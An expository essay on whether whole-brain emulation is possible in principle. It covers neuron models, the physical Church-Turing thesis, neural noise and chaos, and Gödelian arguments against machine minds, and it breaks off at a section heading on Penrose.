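# Whole-brain emulation in principle, and the "box of a trillion souls"

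## What is claimed, and the ideas it rests on

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technique for running a brain on a computer. Its proponents would scan a particular brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it, expecting it to behave as the brain did. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human being. The scientist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has imagined the idea leading eventually to a civilisation that consists of "a box of a trillion souls", with a trillion digital human minds running in one machine. ("Soul" here means one such mind and has no religious sense.) In *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016), he describes an ordinary rock next to the box, with electrons moving inside it in equally elaborate ways, and asks how the two differ.

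The picture reads like a single forecast, but it takes at least six claims to reach it:

1. Neural behaviour is computable, meaning that some step-by-step procedure could reproduce what neurons do.
2. Someone could measure a particular brain well enough to copy it.
3. The copy would have experiences.
4. The copy would be the same person as the original.
5. A civilisation of such copies is physically possible, given the limits on computing, memory and energy.
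6. Such a civilisation is worth wanting.

Wolfram tends to take several of these together. In Scientific American's *A World Run with Code*, he starts from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the thesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. He then moves directly to the belief that human minds, including consciousness, can exist in purely digital form. But the principle concerns only how sophisticated a computation is, and determining whether a computation involves subjective experience requires a theory of mind.

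The idea is much older than Wolfram's phrase. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, trace it to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells without any break in consciousness. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized a technical version in his book *Mind Children* (1988), in which software replaces a conscious brain neuron by neuron. A year later Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis of the engineering. Their report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007 and supplied definitions that researchers still use. By then Wolfram was approaching the subject from a different direction. In *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition* (2010), a talk at Harvard, he said of the far future that "we're reduced to computations." He spoke of the box of a trillion souls in his keynote at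 the SXSW festival in March 2014, if not earlier. In an interview that VentureBeat (2014) published afterwards, he compared the box with a bucket of water. By 2016 he was comparing it with a rock instead.

### Neurons and Turing machines

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by electricity. It has a voltage across its membrane, and at rest the inside of the cell is roughly 70 millivolts below the outside. Branches called dendrites gather signals from other neurons, and each signal nudges the voltage up or down. If enough upward nudges arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, and positively charged sodium ions rush in. The voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or so. This pulse, called a spike, then runs along the axon, the cell's outgoing fibre. Spikes are close to all-or-nothing, so a stronger input usually makes a neuron fire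 more often, while the size of each spike stays about the same.

A synapse is the junction at which one neuron passes its signal to another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Depending on the type of synapse, this pushes the receiving cell towards its threshold or away from it. Synapses also differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which is why most neuroscientists look for memory there. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A connectome maps which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses, but does not by itself show what these chemicals are doing at a given moment.

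In the simplest description, a neuron adds up its inputs, compares the total with a threshold, fires or stays silent, and starts again. This resembles a small program, which makes the first claim attractive. To state the claim exactly, we need a definition of "program", and Alan Turing gave the standard one in 1936.

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. These steps are sufficient, with enough tape and time, to compute anything that an ordinary computer can. Turing also showed that one machine, the universal machine, can imitate every other by reading a description of it from the tape. A universal machine can be very simple. Wolfram told VentureBeat that he had offered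 $25,000 for a proof or disproof that a machine with two states and three symbols was universal, and that a young man in England sent him a proof in about four months.

A function is computable if some Turing machine can work it out. This mathematical definition implies nothing about brains on its own. The physical Church–Turing thesis adds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system does, to any stated accuracy. If the thesis is true and the brain is a physical system, then a Turing machine can compute what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom rest brain emulation on this thesis, although they need slightly less than all of it, because they can allow uncomputable processes in the brain that make no relevant difference to behaviour.

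### Simulation and emulation

A computer model can match a brain in two quite different ways. A simulation matches the outputs, whether or not it works the same way inside. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Suppose that a system has a state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* under an input *I*, and that a rule *g* turns the state into an output *O*:

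*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with a state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* under a one-to-one pairing of their states.

Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for any model of a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference between the model and the original grows until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own background noise. An emulated person might then choose tea where the original chose coffee, but the choice must be one the original might have made.

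*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the writing and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because any physical trace the memory left in the brain would also be in the emulation.

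The diary fails because it holds far less information than one would need to pin down the brain that wrote it, and a fuller record would not easily close the gap. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a recording of everything a person senses and does over a lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. They compare this with the brain's synaptic strengths, of which there are at least 10¹⁴, spread among about 10²² possible connections. Listing which of those connections exist would take close to 3 × 10¹⁵ bits if the wiring followed no pattern, more than ten times what the recording contains. The comparison is rough, because real wiring does follow patterns, which lowers the figure, and including the synaptic strengths would raise it. Still, it casts serious doubt on reconstructing a brain from its owner's behaviour. Wolfram, who has kept some 25 years of his email and 20 years of his keystrokes,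 has said that he should be able to train an "avatar" on them that does what he can do. By the definitions above, the avatar would be a simulation of Wolfram, however well it imitated him.

An emulation reproduces a system only at some chosen level of detail. Software that emulates an old games console reproduces the contents of the memory and the operations of the processor, but ignores the currents in individual transistors. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain can be ignored in this way. The builders of a brain emulation would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but they would not need to know how thinking works. Zanichelli and colleagues call a brain model "whole" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the brain it represents.

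### Functionalism

The claim that an emulated brain would have a mind depends on a view of what minds are, usually functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. For example, bodily damage typically causes pain, which in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. For a functionalist, anything with an inner state that plays this whole role is in pain, whether the state occurs in neurons or in silicon. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that different materials can realise the same mental state, much as a working valve can be made of brass or plastic.

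An emulation reproduces causal roles, so a functionalist who thinks it has reproduced the right ones should accept that it has a mind. The same functionalist can deny that the diary model has one, even if it answers a hundred questions exactly as the emulation does. Functionalism concerns the inner states between question and answer, and the diary model was not built to share those with the author. Critics reply that a description of everything pain does could still leave out how it feels. The philosopher John Searle, for instance, has argued that replacing a brain's neurons bit by bit would gradually remove conscious experience.

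### Which claims depend on which

Whether a brain can be computed is independent of whether it can be copied. A brain might be computable but impossible to measure well enough to copy, because the instruments destroy or miss something that matters. We can also imagine duplicating a brain atom by atom, in living tissue, even if no computer could predict what it would do next. Sandberg and Bostrom think such a duplicate would pass every test they propose, except possibly the one for personal identity.

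Those tests form a series of levels, and the higher ones help to separate behaviour, experience and identity. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. A "social role-fit emulation" can fill a role in society, and at the limit people who knew the original could not tell the two apart. A "mind emulation" has the same kind of experiences as the original. A "personal identity emulation" continues the original so that the original could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom see no need for strong metaphysical assumptions up to the role-fit level, but they have to assume multiple realisability once experience is involved. A laboratory could therefore fully reproduce the original's behaviour without settling whether the emulation has the same kind of experiences or continues the original's identity.

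An emulation could be conscious without being the same person as the original. If a technician runs one scan on two machines, both copies may be conscious and remember the same childhood, but there are two of them and there was only one original. Identity depends much more on experience than experience does on identity, since few people would count a machine that feels nothing as their own survival. An emulation of a generic human brain, not copied from any particular person, could also have experiences if any emulation could.

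Whether a trillion such minds could physically exist is largely a matter of quantities. It also depends on computability, because the minds have to run as programs, but hardly on experience, since a trillion programs that felt nothing would need the same hardware and power. Whether the box would be good depends mainly on experience, because if the copies have none, it is hard to see for whom it would be good. Identity matters to someone who hopes to outlive her body, but not to someone who thinks of the copies as descendants. Even if the other five claims were all true, the future they describe could be one that nobody ought to choose. When a VentureBeat interviewer admitted to finding the box deeply uncomfortable, Wolfram answered that it made him uncomfortable too.

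### Possible in principle, feasible, and likely soon

Disputes about emulation often go wrong because one side argues that it is possible while the other disputes how soon it will happen. Something is possible in principle if no law of logic or nature forbids it. It is feasible if people could do it with instruments, computers and energy they could obtain. Calling it likely soon is a forecast, which needs evidence about rates of progress and how much money and effort people will put in.

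Sandberg and Bostrom give an example of an emulation that might work in principle but never be practical. They think that simulating every particle in a brain, following the equations of quantum mechanics, would plausibly be enough even if the mind turned out to depend on quantum effects, but that the computing power required might be permanently out of reach. The physical Church–Turing thesis doesn't show that emulation is practical either, because a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. A practical emulation would have to use a much coarser description of the brain, and experiments would have to show whether that is good enough.

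Dates are even less certain. Wolfram holds that effective human immortality, by biological or digital means, "inevitably will be achieved", but gives no date. In 1989 Merkle predicted that a complete analysis of the cellular connections in something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". He may still be right on a generous reading of "a few", but Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses measured about one cubic millimetre.

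## The argument that a computer can reproduce what neurons do

The case for a computable brain usually rests on three premises:

1. The physics of a brain's cells, together with the inputs that reach them, fixes what the brain does.
2. A computer can work out that physics to any stated accuracy.
3. Some finite accuracy is enough, because neurons are noisy.

If all three hold, some program differs from the brain no more than the brain would differ from itself if it went through the same situation twice. The argument shows only that such a program exists. It might be impossible to find or too large to run. Most of the dispute is over whether a computer can work out the physics and how much accuracy is enough.

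### The physics of a spike

The first premise would be false if something outside physics, such as an immaterial mind, could open an ion channel. No experiment has found this happening in a neuron. The inputs have to include everything that reaches the cells, such as hormones, blood sugar and temperature, as well as sights and sounds. If some physical events are random, as most readings of quantum mechanics imply, then physics fixes only the probabilities of what a brain will do. The argument is compatible with this as long as its conclusion is also about probabilities.

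Some of the best early evidence came from the squid, which has an axon thick enough to take an electrode. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across the membrane of this axon at a series of fixed values and measured the current at each. In 1952 they published equations that fitted the measurements. They then used the equations to calculate how fast a spike should travel, which had played no part in the fitting, and got 18.8 metres per second. The speed they measured was 21.2. Their main equation is:

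*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*₁*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*₁) − *g*₂*n*⁴(*V* − *E*₂) − *g*₃(*V* − *E*₃)

Here *V* is the voltage, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the incoming current. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels, and a general leak. In each, *g* is the maximum conductance and *E* is the voltage at which that current would stop. The quantities *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation of the form d*m*/d*t* = *α*(*V*)(1 − *m*) − *β*(*V*)*m*, where *α* and *β* are the rates at which gates open and close at a given voltage.

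A small rise in voltage makes *m* grow within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further and opens more gates. More slowly, *h* falls as the sodium channels shut, and *n* rises as the potassium channels open and let potassium out, so the voltage drops back. Together these four equations produce the whole spike, and a computer can solve them in small time steps.

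### One neuron, step by step

Zanichelli and colleagues place the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at the detailed end of the range of neuron models and "integrate-and-fire" units at the simple end. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has an exact solution, which makes it easy to see what "to any stated accuracy" means. Its voltage obeys

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *D*

until it reaches a threshold, when the model records a spike and resets. The resting voltage is *V*₀, *D* is the drive from other neurons, and the time constant *τ* sets how quickly the voltage responds. Take *τ* = 20 milliseconds, a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50 and a steady drive of 20. Starting from rest, the exact solution is

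*V*(*t*) = −65 + 20(1 − e^(−*t*/20))

The drive would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts, to −45 millivolts, and the neuron fires once the voltage has risen by 15. This happens when e^(−*t*/20) falls to one quarter, at *t* = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 milliseconds.

A program that steps forward 1 millisecond at a time closes one twentieth of the remaining distance to −45 at each step. The voltage goes from −65 to −64, then to −63.05, then to about −62.15. After 27 steps it stands at −50.007, just short of the threshold, so the program records the spike at 28 milliseconds. Smaller steps bring the answer closer:

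| Size of step | Steps needed | Spike time found | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 28 | 28 ms | 0.27 ms late |
| 0.1 ms | 277 | 27.7 ms | 0.03 ms early |
| 0.01 ms | 2,772 | 27.72 ms | 0.006 ms early |

Using more steps makes the error smaller, but even a tiny error can matter when the drive is almost exactly 15 millivolts, just enough to bring the voltage to the threshold. With a drive of 15.001 millivolts the neuron fires after about 192 milliseconds, and with 14.999 it never fires. However many decimal places a program uses, the true drive could be too close to 15 millivolts for the program to determine whether the neuron fires.

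The problem arises because the model has a perfectly sharp threshold. In a real neuron the voltage jitters, so the probability of a spike rises smoothly as the drive increases. A program can approximate a smooth probability to any desired accuracy, even at the point where it cannot determine whether an idealised, noiseless neuron would fire.

### From neurons to physics in general

A brain also contains genes, diffusing chemicals and thousands of kinds of protein that neither model includes, so the brain might not be computable although the models are. To argue that it is, proponents rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that any physical process is computable.

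This claim is easy to confuse with the thesis that Alonzo Church and Turing put forward in 1936, which was about effective methods, meaning routines such as long division that a person could follow with pencil and paper. Logicians have strong evidence for that thesis, since several independent attempts to define such a method all arrived at the same class of functions, but the evidence does not cover how neurons behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes that people often misunderstand the thesis, particularly in recent philosophy of mind.

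Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, was among the first to try to prove something similar about machines. In 1980 he set out four principles for devices that move in separate steps from one state to the next under a fixed rule. Each state must have a finite description, the device can have only a limited number of layers of parts within parts, and the small parts that make up a state must come from a limited stock and fit back together in only one way. The fourth principle, local causation, is that a part's next state depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything such a device can.

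Local causation lets a Turing machine update the device one neighbourhood at a time, and *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) states that the simulation cannot proceed without it. According to the same paper, it is difficult to imagine a realisable device that breaks Gandy's principles. They are an abstract version of two physical limits, a minimum size for components and a maximum speed for signals, and *Practical intractability* (2012) reports that many artificial neural nets satisfy a later set of axioms based on them. Gandy thought that his machines included every ideal physical machine, but Copeland and Shagrir (2007) disagree in *Physical computation*.

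A brain is slow and its chemistry is local, so it fits the spirit of these principles well. But Gandy's theorem does not cover brains, because their voltages vary continuously and their ion channels open and close at random.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version that could include such systems. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he proposed that a universal machine working by "finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could actually exist in finite form. By "finite means" he meant that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step, that this motion depends only on a finite part of the machine, and that the rule for the motion can be stated finitely. He pointed out that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics. Classical quantities vary along a continuum, but a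 tape can hold only countably many different finite inputs, so most classical states cannot be described exactly on it.

Deutsch then described a universal quantum computer and argued that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which is roughly a system with a limited number of perfectly distinguishable states. The argument relies on the fact that a real system always exchanges some heat with its surroundings. The quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine. If nature works as Deutsch supposed, a brain that used quantum effects might compute some things faster than a classical machine, but it would compute nothing that a Turing machine could not.

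*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* questions the link Deutsch drew between his physical principle and the 1936 thesis. It argues that the principle is not the real basis for the theory of computation, because Church and Turing were trying to describe effective calculation, not the limits of machines. This objection does not directly undermine brain emulation, but it means that the physical thesis needs its own evidence and cannot rely on the near-certainty of the mathematical one.

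### How much information fits in a brain

Deutsch left open whether real systems have finite-dimensional state spaces, which is a question for physics. As evidence that they do, he cited a limit due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. If the thermodynamics of black holes is right, a region enclosed by a surface of area *A* can have at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *G* is the gravitational constant and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. For a sphere 10 centimetres in radius, big enough to hold a human brain, the limit is about 10⁶⁸ bits.

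Bekenstein's better-known formula limits a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* to 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits. For 1.5 kilograms of matter in the same sphere, the limit is about 4 × 10⁴² bits. Nobody thinks a brain uses anything close to that, but because the limit is finite, no synapse can store a number with infinitely many meaningful digits if the formula is correct.

### What sort of computability emulation needs

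The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes a "modest" physical thesis from a "bold" one. The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that someone could use a physical device to compute. The user must be able to set the inputs, read the outputs without error and repeat the process, and a rule stated independently of the device must define the correct answers. Every computer built so far fits this thesis, and the entry describes it as plausible.

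A brain's activity may not be a usable computation in this sense, because nobody can reset a brain and run it again. The argument for brain emulation therefore requires a form of the bold thesis, that a computer can approximate any physical process as closely as anyone wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether this is true depends on how the system behaves, what people know about it, which numerical methods they use and how much computing power they have. A shortage of knowledge or computing power would make a brain hard to emulate without making it uncomputable. The more serious problem in principle is that the brain might behave in a way that no method could approximate.

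Quantum theory allows uncomputable behaviour. Its basic postulates require only that a closed system change by a "unitary" rule, one that preserves total probability, and a mathematician can write down a unitary rule with the answers to an uncomputable problem built into it. In *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, Arrighi and Dowek (2011) proved a quantum version of Gandy's theorem from further postulates, such as limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. If those postulates hold in nature, such rules do not occur. This is a reason to accept the premise, though the theorem is about idealised physics and nobody has tested it on a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the premise and thinks that a future theory of quantum gravity will contain something uncomputable.

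### Equations with no computable solution

There are also exceptions in ordinary mathematics. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards studied the wave equation, which describes sound and light. They constructed a starting wave that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, but the equation turns it, after a fixed time, into a wave that no computer can calculate. This is possible because waves arriving from all sides can come to a focus, where the result depends on the *slope* of the starting wave as well as its height. A computer may be able to calculate a curve's height everywhere but not its slope, if the curve has ever finer wiggles that are very low but steep.

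It is hard to see how a brain could use this. The starting wave needs structure at ever smaller scales, without end, but brain tissue is made of molecules, which limit how fine its structure can be. Voltage along a dendrite also spreads more like heat than like sound, so small wiggles flatten out instead of focusing. Even for the wave equation, the result depends on how one measures error. Pour-El and Richards showed that if error is measured in terms of energy, a computable starting wave always leads to a computable later one.

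Two years earlier they had found a computable differential equation that has no computable solution. That equation has many solutions from the same starting point, whereas the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are smooth enough to have only one, and a solution that is unique in this way is computable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counterexamples of this general kind are consistent with some physical theories and may or may not occur in the actual universe. Nobody has yet identified one in a neuron.

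### Computable does not mean affordable

Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a particle-by-particle quantum simulation of a brain might never be practical. A classical computer generally needs 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* particles that each have two basic states, because the particles can be in any mixture of all their joint arrangements. That is about 10¹⁵ numbers for fifty particles. For three hundred, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has about 10²⁶ atoms.

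The calculation is still computable. Arrighi and Dowek remark that quantum computation "shatters complexity theory, but is innocuous to computability theory". A quantum computer would avoid the exponential memory by representing quantum parts with quantum parts of its own, though it would have to be enormous to emulate a brain.

At the other extreme, a lookup table could make the premise true, but it would be useless. A person receives a finite amount of distinguishable input over a fixed length of time, so in principle a finite table could list every possible input history with the probability of each response. A computer with that table would match the person's outputs for that length of time. But just 300 bits of input would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. The table would also simulate the person rather than emulate them, because nothing in it corresponds to the causes at work inside the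 brain. An emulation requires a level of description between the quantum state and the table, detailed enough to keep the right causes and coarse enough to run. Noise is the main reason to think such a level exists.

### How noisy neurons are

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured noise in living rats, in the part of the cortex that handles signals from the whiskers. They recorded from inside neurons and estimated how far small disturbances spread. From this they calculated that the network itself must make a neuron's voltage vary by roughly 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They call this variation "pure noise" that carries no information.

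In the worked example, the neuron's voltage had to rise 15 millivolts for it to fire. If noise held the voltage 2.2 millivolts too high the whole way, the neuron would reach the threshold after about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 39 if the voltage were held too low by the same amount. Real noise fluctuates, so this exaggerates its effect on timing. Even so, the quarter-millisecond error from running a program in steps of 1 millisecond would be far smaller than the error from noise.

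Other findings suggest that cortical neurons are more exact. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice as they touched things with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief, millisecond-scale periods just after a touch began. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if they came at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* reports that a single cortical neuron in a dish can also give nearly the same series of spikes each time an experimenter stimulates it directly, and attributes most of the variation in living animals to network activity.

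Variation between trials is therefore a poor measure of how much error an emulation can tolerate. Some of it is random and some comes from the state of the rest of the brain, such as whether the animal was alert or had just moved its whiskers. Treating all of it as noise would discard effects that an emulation has to reproduce. *Neural Code* proposes a theory in which the variability is itself part of the code. Even if timing matters, the relevant scale in the touch experiments is about a millisecond, and programs can easily calculate far more finely than that. It is harder to find out which causes of variation belong in the model.

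### Chaos and the single spike

The same rat experiments show why nobody could predict a brain exactly. London and colleagues found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those did the same, five rounds would produce some 17 million extra spikes, and every misfiring neuron would cause a seizure. That does not happen, largely because many of the neurons excited by an extra spike suppress others. But even after the total number of spikes returns to normal, the disturbance can persist as a change in which neurons fire and when.

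Researchers disagree about how strong an effect a single neuron's firing has. *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing Within Layer 2/3* describes the evidence as partly conflicting. In some experiments several dozen neurons had to fire together before a mouse's behaviour changed, while in others one neuron was enough to move a whisker or shift the state of much of the cortex. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* includes results from Kwan and Dan, who stimulated single pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory type, in the visual cortex of mice. Only 20 of 1,152 other pyramidal cells responded, compared with 5 of 17 cells of one inhibitory type.

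*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, from 2025, reports a much wider effect in awake mice. The experimenters used light to drive one neuron for a tenth of a second while they monitored 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the neighbours were firing more and fewer than 1 per cent were firing less. The result isn't directly comparable with the one from rats, because the experimenters used a burst of stimulation rather than adding a single spike. Still, none of these experiments suggests that a neuron's activity stays within that neuron.

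In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows:

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀e^(*kt*)

Here *d*₀ is the starting error and *k* is its growth rate. If *k* is, for illustration, 10 per second, an error of one part in a trillion (10⁻¹²) reaches size 1 in about 2.8 seconds, and the prediction is then worthless. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller delays this by only 0.7 seconds. To predict one particular hour, a program would need about 15,600 correct digits in every starting value.

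A computer could easily store that many digits, and an idealised, noiseless brain would be computable in the strict sense. A real brain, however, does not have those digits to measure. In a neuron with a reasonable membrane capacitance of 100 picofarads, a single ion crossing the membrane changes the voltage by about 1.6 billionths of a volt. That is one ten-millionth of the 15 millivolts between rest and threshold, and at the same rate of growth an error that small would reach size 1 in 1.6 seconds. Ions cross all the time, at moments that depend on the random motion of molecules. Even if someone could return the original brain to the same state to within one ion per neuron, its spikes would soon follow a different pattern from the first time.

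A deterministic program cannot reproduce true randomness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radioactive sample that produces a 1 if an atom decays during a set interval and a 0 otherwise. If the process ran forever, then with probability one, no Turing machine could generate the resulting sequence. Taken literally, this refutes the boldest forms of the physical thesis. It is only a minor problem for emulation, which needs to reproduce the right probabilities rather than any particular sequence of random events. Deutsch notes that a Turing machine with a source of random numbers could imitate, as closely as desired, any finite random process that proceeds in discrete steps.

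### Continuous signals

A brain might still gain something by working with continuous quantities, as a neural network can in theory. Any infinite list of yes-or-no answers can be written as the digits of one real number, including the answers to problems no Turing machine can solve, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied networks whose connection strengths are exact real numbers. With the right strengths, such a network can look up these answers and so compute more than any Turing machine. If synapses worked this way, the second premise would fail.

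Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small amounts of analogue noise reduce the power of such systems to that of finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no tape, so it is weaker than a Turing machine. In their model, the state of the network is a point in a limited region of space. At each step a rule moves the point, and noise then moves it again at random. The network must answer yes or no to a string of inputs, with a chance of being right that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

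If two states are close enough together, the noise spreads both over nearly the same range of later states, so the network cannot reliably give different answers from them. The region therefore has room for only a finite number of states that the network can reliably distinguish. An earlier conference version of Maass and Orponen's paper applies this to networks of spiking neurons by treating each neuron's recent history, about 30 milliseconds in a biological system, as part of the state. The limit holds even if the network has unlimited time and its settings are arbitrary real numbers. The noise need only have probabilities that vary smoothly, or smoothly within each of a finite number of pieces.

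Maass and Sontag found a tighter limit for networks with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Such a network cannot reliably do even a task as easy as reporting whether a string began with 0, if the string's length is unlimited. The noise always has some chance of moving the network from any state to any other, so information about the first symbol fades as the string gets longer.

Brains can still be powerful computers under these theorems. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, with an astronomical number of states, and a person with a pencil can use paper as the tape. The theorems concern only yes-or-no answers from idealised networks that move in steps, so they cannot establish that a program would capture everything a brain does. They do show that networks with this kind of noise can't reliably use the infinitely fine detail of continuous signals, which makes it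 more reasonable to round the signals off.

### What a copy could reproduce

An emulation must match the whole distribution of the brain's possible behaviour. Being "no more different from the brain than the brain is from itself" is not enough. Suppose that a neuron fires at random between 8 and 12 times a second, and a model always fires exactly 10 times. The model will usually be closer to the neuron's behaviour on a given trial than another trial would be, but it is still wrong because it has none of the neuron's variation. Deutsch applied the same standard to machines with random outputs, defining two as equivalent if they are statistically indistinguishable in every possible series of experiments.

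Keeping each error smaller than the noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, is also not enough. Independent random errors tend to cancel, so if 10,000 neurons each have a random error of 2 millivolts, the average error is only about 0.02 millivolts. But if a mistake in the model makes every neuron half a millivolt too excitable, the average error is still half a millivolt, however many neurons there are. Errors that build up slowly can be worse. A learning rule that strengthened synapses by 1 per cent too much each day would make them 38 times too strong after a year if nothing corrected it, although nobody would notice 1 per cent in a day's recordings. Finite accuracy is therefore enough, as the third premise claims, only if the remaining errors are like the brain's own noise, and in particular if they do not all go in the same direction or build up over time.

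Researchers can check this for a single cell by injecting the same current many times and comparing the spread of the cell's responses with the spread of the model's. They cannot do the same for a whole person, because someone who repeats a conversation remembers the first one, and nobody can return a brain to its earlier state. The standard still defines what an accurate human emulation would be, but researchers would have to test for it indirectly, piece by piece.

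An emulation that met the standard would do the sorts of things the original might have done, about as often as the original would have done them. The copy of a healthy woman would almost always give her name when asked, because almost every future open to her brain includes that answer. In a choice such as tea or coffee, two runs of the same copy might differ, and neither would be wrong. Someone who wanted to know what the original would have chosen next Tuesday could only work out the odds, probably by running the copy many times, since Wolfram argues that systems like this allow no shortcut.

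## Arguments that the brain does something no computer can

The case for a computable brain would fail if the brain contained a process that no Turing machine could approximate. It would not fail just because a brain process is random or requires a great deal of computation to simulate. Computer scientists call anything beyond what a Turing machine can compute "hypercomputation", and nobody has yet confirmed an example in nature. The best-known argument that brains do it starts from a theorem about mathematics rather than from evidence about the brain.

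### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof stated so exactly that a computer could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, which is the negation of G(F). A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

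The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so some formal system F represents everything it could produce as true.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F).
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

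An engineer could add G(F) to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a particular machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

The trouble is in step 3, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*. The logician Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that conditional statement, so the machine can prove it too. To do better than the machine, a human would have to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove this about itself.

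Lucas anticipated the objection and replied that people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds. People do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement.

The philosopher Putnam (1995) argues in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* that Lucas confused two claims. "The methods mathematicians use are consistent" is an ordinary English sentence, and most mathematicians believe it. The claim that a particular program F is consistent is a very complicated mathematical statement. Putnam imagines a program that simulates an ideal mathematician's brain and fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. Someone could read the whole program and still be unable to tell whether it would ever prove something false.

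An emulated brain would be a program of this kind, though far longer. A woman who let a laboratory scan her brain might know which program was the copy of her. If she trusted her own reasoning, she might then infer that the program was consistent. But she would have identified the program by observation, which is evidence from outside F. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that this is not a contradiction, because Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove on its own.

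### Penrose's two arguments

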